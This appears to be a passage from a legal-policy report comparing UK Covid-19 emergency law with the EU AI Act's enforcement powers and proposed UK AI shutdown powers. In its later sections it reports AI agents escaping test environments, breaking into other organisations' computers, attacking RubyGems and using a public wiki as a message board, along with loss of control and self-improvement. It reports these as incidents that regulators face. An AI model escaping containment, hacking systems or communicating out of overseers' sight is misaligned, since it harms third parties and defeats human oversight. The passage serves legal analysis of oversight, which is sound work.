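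Rees-Mogg's reasoning is stronger as a point about urgency. Emergency regulations are lawful only if the need for them is urgent, and a government that can pass a bill in three days has an alternative. But ministers left the English lockdown out of that bill and imposed it by regulation a few days later, under a procedure in the 1984 Act for cases too urgent for Parliament to approve a draft first. By the spring of 2021 they had used this procedure 86 times. It is difficult to argue that the lockdown was too foreseeable for the Civil Contingencies Act if it was also too urgent for the normal procedure under the 1984 Act.

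Lord Bethell, a junior health minister, gave a different explanation in March 2021. He said the 2004 Act was a last resort with very strict conditions, and ministers could not have used it without amending it. He also told the Lords committee that the government had faced a severe risk of losing in court.

He had some reason to worry. Baroness Hale and Lord Sumption, both former Supreme Court judges, and the barrister Tom Hickman pointed to section 21(5) of the 2004 Act, which favours using existing law where it is adequate. If the 1984 Act already allowed a lockdown, the 2004 Act was arguably unavailable. This seems to be the government's best legal argument, but it was not conclusive. In late March lawyers were publicly disputing whether the 1984 Act went far enough, and section 21(5) makes some allowance for such doubt. The committee noted that some doubt of this kind will nearly always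 exist, and that governments will want to avoid it.

Ministers may also have had political reasons for not using the 2004 Act. The urgent procedure in the 1984 Act gave them 28 days, excluding longer recesses, to get Parliament's approval, compared with seven days under the 2004 Act, and Parliament could not amend the text. The first lockdown regulations were to last six months. Lent (2020) suggested in *We have special legislation to cope with crises like Covid* that ministers might have avoided the 2004 Act because it involved more scrutiny, and many of the Lords committee's witnesses made a similar complaint. Hale and Sumption both thought the 2004 Act's safeguards were more suitable than those in the 1984 Act.

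There was also a more respectable political reason for not using the 2004 Act. UK ministers can use it without the devolved governments' consent, and Aileen McHarg, a professor of public law, suggested that the Coronavirus Act might have seemed more consistent with devolution.

The committee concluded that using the 2004 Act at the outset, even as a stopgap while Parliament passed something better, could have improved oversight. It did not claim that the Act would have solved everything. Ministers would have had to remake the rules every 30 days, and the Act's powers are much broader than those in the 1984 Act. If ministers thought the 2004 Act unsuitable, the committee said, they should have accepted comparable scrutiny voluntarily.

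### Dolan and the choice of Act

The businessman Simon Dolan challenged the lockdown together with one of his employees and a school pupil. Their barrister argued that the 1984 Act let ministers restrict individuals and groups but not the whole population, and that the 2004 Act would have supported the lockdown rules.

The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge on 1 December 2020. Burnett, King and Singh (2020), in *R (Dolan and others) v SSHSC and another*, held that Parliament had written the 2008 powers for exactly this kind of epidemic. They found nothing in the wording that limited the Health Secretary to restricting particular individuals or groups.

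The judges also said it "would appear to be correct" that ministers could have used the 2004 Act, because the pandemic met its definition of an emergency. Rees-Mogg had told MPs the opposite. The judges agreed with the government that the Act was a last resort, but saw no need to decide whether all its conditions were met, since a minister with two available powers may choose between them.

This is the closest any appeal court has come to applying Part 2 to real events, but it is weak authority because the judges had not heard detailed argument on the point and their decision did not depend on it. The court also mentioned, but did not work through, the condition in section 21 that emergency regulations be necessary. If the 1984 Act was as broad as the judges held, and ministers could use it immediately, it is hard to see how that condition could have been met.

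Even a successful challenge might have achieved little, because the government had repealed the regulations in July. The judges therefore treated most of the claim as academic and formally decided only whether the minister had the power to make the regulations. They also seriously doubted whether Dolan had acted promptly enough by filing on 21 May, almost two months after the lockdown began. A company that wanted to overturn an emergency order would have to go to court much faster.

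### What ministers knew in March 2020

Nobody knew how many people in the UK were infected when the lockdown began, because laboratories could test only a small share of them. On 16 March a team led by Neil Ferguson at Imperial College London published a model in which about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody took precautions. That day the government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, estimated that cases were doubling every five to six days. A week later it thought the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days.

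Over two weeks, a number that doubles every six days grows about fivefold, while one that doubles every three days grows about twenty-fivefold. Officials did not know which rate was closer to the truth, but either would soon have filled the hospitals. Reported deaths rose from 55 on 16 March to 335 on 23 March, which was faster than either estimate. Most of those who died had caught the virus weeks earlier, so the death count lagged behind the spread of infection.

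The 1984 Act requires fairly little proof. It applies to an infection that "presents or could present significant harm to human health", and a minister who imposes restrictions must consider them proportionate to their purpose. These provisions set no minimum probability. The preamble to the lockdown regulations described a "serious and imminent threat to public health", and few people disputed this by then.

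Dolan's lawyers disputed the science behind the response. They argued that the Health Secretary had ignored the uncertainty about whether restrictions worked, the unreliability of the Imperial team's evidence, and the harm a lockdown would do to the economy and to people with other illnesses. They also suggested protecting only the most vulnerable. The judges found that the Health Secretary had known about all of these matters. They considered it "neither here nor there" that other people disagreed with some of his expert advisers.

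Burnett and his fellow judges gave the government this latitude because it had taken expert advice about a new virus, was accountable to Parliament, and had eventually obtained Parliament's approval for the regulations. They treated scientific uncertainty mainly as a reason for judges not to intervene. Under the *Pfizer* rule, EU judges would have wanted to see a proper risk assessment first. The claimants in London had to argue that the minister's decision was irrational or disproportionate, and they had little chance of succeeding while deaths were rising.

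### Derogations and the Terheş decision

European governments disagreed about whether a lockdown required a derogation from the Convention. Ten states notified the Council of Europe in the spring of 2020 that they were derogating: Albania, Armenia, Estonia, Georgia, Latvia, Moldova, North Macedonia, Romania, San Marino and Serbia. The UK, France, Germany, Italy and Spain did not, although all five imposed severe restrictions.

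Opponents of derogation argued that it was unnecessary. The Convention already allows proportionate limits on private life, worship and assembly to protect health, and Article 5 even permits detaining people to stop an infectious disease spreading. A derogation would loosen the rules for governments that might abuse the opportunity, without helping those that intended to act proportionately.

Supporters of derogation thought courts would weaken the ordinary rules if they stretched them to cover a lockdown. The exception in Article 5 fits a person with a dangerous infection much better than a healthy population. Derogation also publicly marks the measures as exceptional. A contributor to Strasbourg Observers (2021), a blog about the European Court of Human Rights, feared that without derogation, governments could use the same reasoning to justify similar measures in other claimed crises.

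The Court had a chance to address this when Cristian Terheş, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, complained that his country's 52-day lockdown, from 24 March to 14 May 2020, amounted to house arrest. DW's *ECHR rejects anti-lockdown case from Romanian MEP* (2021) reported that the seven judges unanimously declared his case inadmissible. The European Court of Human Rights' *The lockdown ordered by the authorities to tackle the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) states that the restrictions on his movement had not been severe enough to count as a deprivation of liberty. The Court of Appeal had reached the same conclusion about England in *Dolan*, because people could leave home for many listed purposes or with any other reasonable excuse.

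Romania was one of the states that had derogated, but its derogation did not affect the result because Article 5 did not apply. *Terheş* therefore does not settle whether a pandemic threatens the life of a nation, how early in a pandemic a state may derogate, or how much evidence it needs to do so.

The emergency still influenced the outcome. The judges considered the lockdown's context as well as its type, length and effects. They noted the Romanian president's reasoning that failing to act quickly would have very serious consequences for the right to life. The danger therefore helped Romania at a stage where it did not have to satisfy any of Article 15's conditions. The Strasbourg Observers post also criticised the judges for overlooking the lack of safeguards for individuals in a measure that applied to everyone.

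If most of Europe's larger states could confine their populations without Article 15, a government could hardly need it to restrict an AI company.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

When a problem grows exponentially, a government that waits for two more doublings before acting lets it become four times as large. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* blamed Johnson for delays that allowed infections and deaths to rise, particularly in the autumn of 2020, when he announced the second English lockdown six weeks after he was first advised to impose restrictions. It concluded that when restrictions might be necessary, imposing them sooner was better. Some measures of AI capability have also doubled within months, so a government that waits for certainty may have to deal with much more powerful systems.

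The Inquiry most harshly criticised the government's response in the autumn, because ministers by then understood the virus better and had already seen the harm delay could do. It found Johnson's hesitation in the early weeks understandable. The evidence about AI in late 2026 is closer to the evidence about the virus in early 2020, or weaker.

By March 2020 Covid-19 had killed thousands of people in China and Italy, and hundreds in the UK. Scientists knew that infected people passed the virus to others through contact, so the epidemic would slow if people met less often. Twice as many infections meant roughly twice as many people in danger. No comparable rule connects AI capability with harm. A model that can complete tasks twice as long as its predecessor could is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and there are no recorded deaths from recursive self-improvement.

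Ministers could also check whether the lockdown was working. They had to review the restrictions every 21 days and end any that were no longer necessary, and they could use hospital admissions to help them decide. A pause in AI training would have no comparable measure. If nothing went wrong, supporters could say the pause had worked and opponents could say there had never been any danger. A lockdown in England also reduced infections there whatever other countries did, but a UK pause would not slow a laboratory in California.

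One legal difference favours using the 2004 Act for AI. The best reason for not making emergency regulations for Covid-19 was that Parliament had already passed a public health law, and Britain has no equivalent law for advanced AI models. On the other hand, ministers could hardly call accelerating AI unforeseen after receiving AISI's letter. If Rees-Mogg and Gove were right, official warnings of a danger would make the Act harder to use. That would be perverse, and the remarks in *Dolan* suggest that a court would reject their view.

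### The reviews of the 2004 Act

Officials had based the Coronavirus Act on draft legislation drawn up after a simulated flu outbreak in 2016, but they had not consulted Parliament about that draft. The Lords committee recommended that governments consult Parliament on draft emergency legislation in future. In the *Government response to the Lords Constitution Committee's report on COVID-19*, UK ministers promised only to "always endeavour" to provide opportunities for this.

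The Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, published in 2025, examined the choice of statute but did not rule on whether ministers had been wrong to avoid the 2004 Act. It recommended that the government review whether the Act could serve as an interim framework until Parliament passed a more specific law, which is close to the Lords committee's idea of a stopgap. The review was to consider changes to the time limits and the "triple lock" of conditions, and to produce clear guidance on when ministers could use the powers. The UK government agreed to examine these points. It was less receptive to a recommendation that urgent public health regulations normally expire within two months, and said it would choose the procedure case by case.

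The government must review the Act's 2005 emergency planning regulations every five years. Its reviews in 2017 and 2022 also covered the Act as a whole, as does the current one, which is due before Parliament by March 2027. The Cabinet Office invited views from 14 July to 4 October 2026 and promised to respond within 12 weeks of closing, by late December.

The Cabinet Office's questionnaire runs to more than 30 pages, mostly about local planning, mayors and the emergency services, and does not mention AI. The Cabinet Office asks whether the definition of an emergency in section 1, which governs planning by local bodies, is still right, but does not ask about the nearly identical definition for emergency powers in section 19. It also asks whether the triple lock, which includes the words "about to occur", is still appropriate. Anyone who thought these words unsuitable for a danger like accelerating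 AI could say so there, or in a general comment of up to 250 words. Changing the wording would take an Act of Parliament.

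## The EU AI Act's powers over general-purpose models, 2024 to 2026

The EU, unlike the UK, already has legal rules for advanced AI models. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models to document them, and to assess and reduce the dangers of the most capable ones. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems such as recruitment software. It did not postpone the Commission's power to fine model providers (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

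The Commission can act without a declared emergency, but it must connect its evidence to a particular model, and the Act must cover that model. Coverage is hardest to establish when a developer uses a model for its own research and does not sell it.

### Which models carry systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many users or because of its "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from the model's developer to the firms that build on it and their customers.

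The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" allows the Commission to consider a harm that has not yet happened. The reference to the value chain fits a flaw that thousands of products inherit from one model, but it fits less well with a danger that reaches the public from a laboratory without passing through a product.

Article 51 provides two ways to classify a model as carrying systemic risk. The first applies to models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when a developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion basic calculations) to train the model. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, estimates that such training costs tens of millions of euros. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before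 training ends. It can argue that its model is an exception, but must supply the evidence.

The second way is for the Commission to decide that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, even if it falls below the threshold. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's size, training data, number of users, autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and access to tools. This power would become more important if AI-assisted research made training much more efficient, since a company could then match the leading models with less computation.

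Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, comes closest to describing recursive self-improvement. It lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the dangers that deserve attention, and also mentions failures of human control. A recital is not binding by itself, and developers already use models to prepare training data for other models without obvious harm. The Commission can therefore treat automated AI development as a possible source of systemic risk, but it must still show how a particular model could cause harm on the scale that Article 3(65) requires.

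### From a suspicion to a request for information

Enforcement can begin with a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's online edition, lets the panel issue a qualified alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification under Article 51. The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the company that provides the model.

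"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of evidence, but the suspicion must concern a particular model. A report that the whole industry is speeding up would not be enough unless the panel could name a model and say what risk it posed. An alert does not oblige the Commission to act. The Commission may follow it up after informing the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and it may use its other powers without an alert.

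Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires and for any further information it needs to check compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. For a government worried about automated research, Article 91 may be the most useful power in the Act, because the Commission could ask how a company tests for that capability and what it has found. The Commission cannot use it to study the industry in general, because each request must help to establish whether the provider is complying.

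### Evaluation and mitigation

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself after consulting the Board, either to check compliance when the company's answers are insufficient or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code.

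The Commission can then request three kinds of measure from a provider under Article 93(1). The first, in point (a), is to meet its basic duties on documentation and copyright. The second, in point (b), is mitigation, which the Commission can request only where an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The third, in point (c), is to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores a request can be fined, so in practice a request is close to an order.

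For mitigation, the evidence must be strong and must come from an evaluation. A letter from AISI, a company's own estimates or a persuasive academic paper could give the AI Office reasons to open an evaluation, but could not replace one. The EU courts' rule against mere conjecture would presumably apply to the evaluation as well.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed. This may be the most likely outcome when the danger is uncertain. For example, a company might agree to keep its agents off the internet until it had fixed its test environment, and neither side would have to prove how dangerous the model was.

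### Whether a recall needs the same concern

The only express condition on a recall under Article 93(1)(c) is "where necessary and appropriate", which applies to all three kinds of measure. The provision does not mention an evaluation or a serious concern. Read literally, it means the Commission could order a model off the EU market on weaker evidence than it needs to require a new safeguard.

The layout of the European Commission's text supports that reading, because the words about serious concern appear only inside point (b). Point (c) also applies to every general-purpose model, including those without systemic risk. If the provider of a modest model persistently refused to respect copyright law, the Commission might want to remove the model from the market, and requiring evidence of systemic risk first would make no sense. In practice, a model already causing damage might also have to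 come off the market before the AI Office could finish testing it.

The opposing argument is based on the severity of the measure. It would be odd for legislators to require an official evaluation before a company had to add a filter, but not before it had to withdraw a product worth billions. On this view, point (c) is the last resort in a sequence, and a recall based on systemic risk needs at least the concern that point (b) requires. Proportionality also supports this view, because the Commission could hardly rule out mitigation without examining the model.

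A third possibility is to treat point (c) as a remedy for breaches of the Act. Recital 164 presents recalls and risk mitigation as ways to enforce a provider's obligations. The Commission would then have to identify a duty the provider had failed to meet, such as the Article 55 duty to reduce systemic risks. It would not always need an Article 92 evaluation to do so.

The literal reading of the article is probably correct, but a court would probably still expect what the proportionality argument calls for. If the Commission recalled a model because of a possible danger without evaluating the model, it would need a convincing explanation of why it could not wait. A temporary restriction would be much easier to defend than a permanent withdrawal.

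### Hearings, appeals and fines

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general law on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, it can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

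This urgency exception is the closest these provisions come to an emergency procedure. It shortens the process without lowering the standard of evidence, so an urgent request for mitigation would still need a supporting evaluation.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The Commission can impose a fine if the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act, refused to give information or access, supplied misleading answers, or ignored a measure requested under Article 93. Before doing so, it must share its preliminary findings with the provider and hear its reply.

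The EU's courts have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. They would probably defer more to the Commission's technical judgement on a recall, reviewing it mainly for manifest error. A provider could ask a judge to suspend a recall while its case continued, as Pfizer did unsuccessfully with the antibiotics ban.

### Serious concern, serious risk and serious incident

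EU law uses the word "serious" in three similar phrases that serve different purposes. A *serious and substantiated concern* is a judgement about what a model might do, and it allows the Commission to request mitigation.

*Serious risk* is a term from general product safety law. Under the 2019 regulation on market surveillance, a product presents a serious risk when the combined probability and severity of harm require rapid intervention by the authorities, even if the effects are not immediate. National authorities apply this test to products such as toys and electrical goods. Article 93 does not explicitly combine probability and severity, so an official who described a general-purpose model as a "serious risk" would be using the test for a different power.

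Article 3(49) defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The term covers only incidents that have already had one of these effects. Under Article 55, a provider of a systemic-risk model must report relevant information about such incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

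An incident can support a concern about the future without proving it. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the incident may show that its developer's test environment was weak, or that the model ignores limits it has been given. Only the second would be useful evidence of how a more capable successor might behave. A model could also become dangerously good at building other models without causing any incident that its provider had to report.

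### What the Code of Practice requires

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but it does not explain in detail how. In July 2025 a group of independent experts completed a voluntary Code of Practice to supply that detail. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition, reproduces its text. Companies can sign the Code to show how they comply, or satisfy the Commission in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

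Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks, including loss of control. The Code describes this as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation of other AI systems as possible causes. It also tells companies to consider whether a model can automate AI research and development. Signatories therefore cannot leave recursive self-improvement out of their assessments just because it seems speculative.

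Each signatory must define in advance which risks it will accept, then use its assessment to decide whether to keep developing the model, release it or use it. Before it puts a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a report explaining its assessment and safeguards. Signatories must also report serious incidents throughout a model's life. Under the Code, the first report is due within two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and later for some other harms.

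The Code's weakness is that companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk. It does not set a speed of AI-assisted research, or a level of automation, at which development must stop. The AI Office can question a company's criteria, and the Commission has an obvious starting point for an investigation if a company breaks its own rules. But a cautious developer and a reckless one could make opposite decisions about similar models and both claim to have followed the Code.

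### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they go on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception for models used in research, development or prototyping before release. Legislators did not want to regulate every experiment, but the exclusion is a problem if the danger is that a company will use an unreleased model to build a stronger one.

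The Commission argues that the exclusion is narrower than it looks. It told Soares that the duty to control systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). In its 2025 questions and answers, it reasons that a company must notify the Commission when it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can be before training ends, and that Article 55 expressly covers risks that may stem from a model's *development*. These duties would mean little if the Act did not apply before release.

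That argument is strong for a model that the company intends to sell. The European Commission describes these as duties for models "intended for, but prior to, the placing on the market". It also says that a model at different stages of development is still the same model, so a company could not escape the duties by calling an early version of a future product an experiment.

Suppose instead that a company in San Francisco trains a model above the threshold and uses it only to design the next one. It does not sell the first model or offer it to anyone else.

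The best argument for applying the Act to internal use comes from recital 97. The recital exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential for serving outside customers and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". In its questions and answers, the Commission reads this as removing the internal-use exemption from such models. Its guidelines of July 2025 also treat internal use as placing a model on the market where that use is essential to a product or service for others.

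A company would reply that a recital can help judges interpret an article but cannot contradict one, and that Article 2(8) contains no exception for systemic risk. It could add that the recital's last words apply only to general-purpose models. If the Act's definition excludes a model still used for research before release, that model is not a general-purpose model, however dangerous it is. The argument is technical, but it follows the wording closely.

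The Act also applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU. If the San Francisco company gave its engineers in Dublin a research assistant built on the internal model, the Commission could argue that the company had put the assistant into service there, and that the underlying model counted as being on the market. The company could avoid this argument by not giving the assistant to its European staff.

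A more promising route is through the next model the company develops. Once the company plans to sell that model in the EU, it must assess risks arising from how it developed the model, including the internal model's role. The Commission could then ask how much of the work the internal model did and who checked it. The answers might come months after they would have been most useful, and the Commission could not use this route if the company kept both models private.

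Even if the Act covers an internal model, the Commission's strongest measures would have little effect, because a company cannot withdraw a model it never put on the market. Mitigation under Article 93(1)(b) could in principle change how the company uses the model, but only after the AI Office had gained access and completed an evaluation.

Experts disagree about the extent of the Commission's powers. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on models still in testing, because the Act is product law based on concepts such as "placing on the market". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes that Brussels has the legal powers it needs, but the last power he lists, restricting or recalling dangerous models, refers to those "placed on the EU market". Harshvardhan Pandit, who studies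 AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a provider can say it has shut a model down and moved to another. He would rather examine whether companies keep the promises they made in the Code.

The Act probably applies to an internal model if it is an early version of a product for the EU market, or if its work is essential to a service there. It probably does not apply to a model that a company outside the EU uses only for AI research, except indirectly through that model's successors.

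The incidents of 2026 fall between these examples because the models were still being tested when they affected other people's computers. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and a lawyer might argue that a test becomes one when an agent escapes onto the internet. But the Act's definition of such testing describes a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in fits that definition poorly. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers thought the research exemption put testing outside the Commission's powers.

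### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission knew about the first hacking incidents before it could enforce the rules. Officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the cases before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office and had opened a confidential whistleblower channel. When its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission named loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

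The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, and the other concerned copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that about ten companies had received the safety questions and about twenty the copyright questions. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes her as confirming that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among those questioned.

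The safety questions covered protection of the models, outside testing, and monitoring of models already on the market. According to Constantin, the Commission also asked about the environments in which companies run their models and whether the models could break out of them. The requests came with guidance on how an external evaluation should work.

More incidents came to light in September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and the Commission said the company had filed an incident report. Researchers then revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software-sharing service, in May. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted the report the Act required for that incident.

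The RubyGems attack could give the Commission its simplest case for a fine, because it would only have to show that OpenAI had failed to report a past event, not predict what a future model might do. OpenAI might answer that the attack happened during testing, which Article 2(8) of the Act excludes, or that it did not cause the kind of harm that makes an incident serious. Judges might therefore have to rule on Article 2(8) in a dispute about a missing report, well before anyone asks them about recursive self-improvement.

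On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases and where necessary" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents. Regnier did not say which evidence would justify a recall.

Around the same time, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and began testing them. The Commission was also building secure environments to examine models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Both efforts could help the AI Office evaluate models. But ENISA's results would not automatically count as an Article 92 evaluation, because the AI Office has to conduct one itself or through experts the Commission appoints.

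By October, reporters were calling the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic an investigation. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. It also reported that the AI Office considered the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, though Constantin, who relayed the story, had not independently confirmed this.

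On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Three days later, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies had been filing reports but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she suspected that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She added that the Commission always starts with requests for information but can also open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

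Her remarks show how dependent the Commission still was on the companies it supervised. Starting with a request is reasonable, since it takes little effort and may reveal whether stronger measures are necessary. But a regulator cannot ask about an incident that neither it nor the company has noticed. The Commission also had political reasons to move carefully. President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American firms in July, after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law.

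Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted the Commission to follow the information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also complained that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

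The Commission had so far asked mainly about agents that escaped from tests and how companies secured their models, but its officials were also following the automation of AI research. On 16 November, according to Uuk, the AI Office gave the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside organisations, a review of technical developments that covered capabilities, incidents and "AI R&D automation". To act on research automation, the AI Office would have to connect the trend to a particular model and then evaluate that model.

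## Proposals for a UK emergency power over AI, 2025 to 2026

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. AISI tests the most capable models with their developers' agreement. In 2025 and 2026 a think tank, a group of MPs and several peers proposed giving ministers emergency powers over AI, and the government responded with narrower powers of its own. Parliament considered most of these ideas as amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Because that Bill protects the computer networks behind essential services, any amendment adding an AI emergency had to define it as a problem in a network.

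### What the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found missing

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank in London, published *Preparing for AI security incidents* on 30 September 2025. Its main finding was that "the UK Government does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", as quoted in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. Existing safeguards relied heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies. According to TIME, which saw the report before publication, the powers the think tank wanted for officials included making technology companies share information, and restricting public access to AI models in an emergency such as a terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

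Emergency regulations under the 2004 Act can prohibit almost any activity, so a minister facing a real disaster could probably order a British data centre to switch off a model. The finding is therefore too sweeping if it means that ministers could do nothing. But the Act does not help ministers prepare, because they can make these regulations only once an emergency has begun or is about to begin, and the regulations expire after 30 days. Without such regulations, the Act does not require an AI company to install a means of shutting its systems down, keep a secure line to the government or disclose the results of its own tests.

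The argument for a new power is therefore strongest when it concerns information, which is most useful before anyone can declare an emergency. The Centre linked its proposals to a planned UK AI bill. Parliamentarians who did not want to wait for that bill turned to the cyber bill, which the government introduced in November 2025.

### Sobel's "last-resort powers"

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, told the Commons on 2 June 2026 that the UK lacked the "sovereign capability to pull the plug" during a dangerous AI cyberattack or a takeover of its data centres. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he describes his amendment as a last-resort kill switch. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, eleven MPs supported it, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman and Labour's John McDonnell.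 Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, also backed it.

Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), ministers would make regulations giving a Secretary of State the power to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre", in an "AI security or operational emergency". The amendment's definition of an emergency differs from the one in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 on almost every point.

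| | 2004 Act, sections 19 and 21 | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What must exist | "an event or situation" | "a security or operational compromise" of a relevant network or information system |
| When | it "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur" | "there is" a compromise |
| Cause | anything, for harm to human welfare; war or terrorism, for harm to national security | the use or operation of an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" |
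| Harm | "serious damage" | "large-scale disruption" to critical infrastructure or essential services, "significant degradation" of security, defence or intelligence capabilities, or "severe, large-scale harm to human life" |
| Likelihood | "threatens"; "may cause" | "a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to" the harm |
| Minister's certainty | "satisfied" | "reasonable grounds to believe" |

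The most important difference is that Sobel's amendment is written in the present tense. Under the 2004 Act a minister can act when a dangerous situation is about to occur, but under the amendment an AI system must already have compromised a network or helped to compromise one. Evidence that AI research was accelerating would not meet the amendment's test, however alarming.

The amendment also defines "used or deployed" to mean that the AI system has been made available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to those who run essential services. That seems to exclude a model that a company uses only for its own research, as the AI Act probably does. A lawyer might argue that the Bill makes large data centres an essential service, so a developer with its own data centre has made the model available to one, but a court might find that argument too strained.

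Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, said the amendment would also help if the government had reason to believe that superintelligent AI was "being developed on UK soil". But the amendment mentions superintelligent AI only where it requires ministers to report to Parliament every six months on the possible causes of AI emergencies. Ministers would have to describe a dangerous development project in those reports, but could not use the new shutdown power to stop it until something had gone wrong.

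The amendment is also stricter about probability. Lord Lucas tried and failed in 2004 to make ministers consider how likely the damage was, and "reasonable likelihood" has roughly the effect he wanted. The phrase has no fixed meaning, but it must require more than a remote possibility. "Reasonable grounds to believe" resembles wording that the government rejected in 2004 because it thought the courts would require reasonableness anyway.

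The amendment defines national security emergencies more broadly than the 2004 Act, whose national security definition requires war or terrorism. If a faulty AI agent disabled an intelligence agency's systems and no enemy was involved, Sobel's definition could cover the incident, but the 2004 Act's would not.

### What the amendment leaves out

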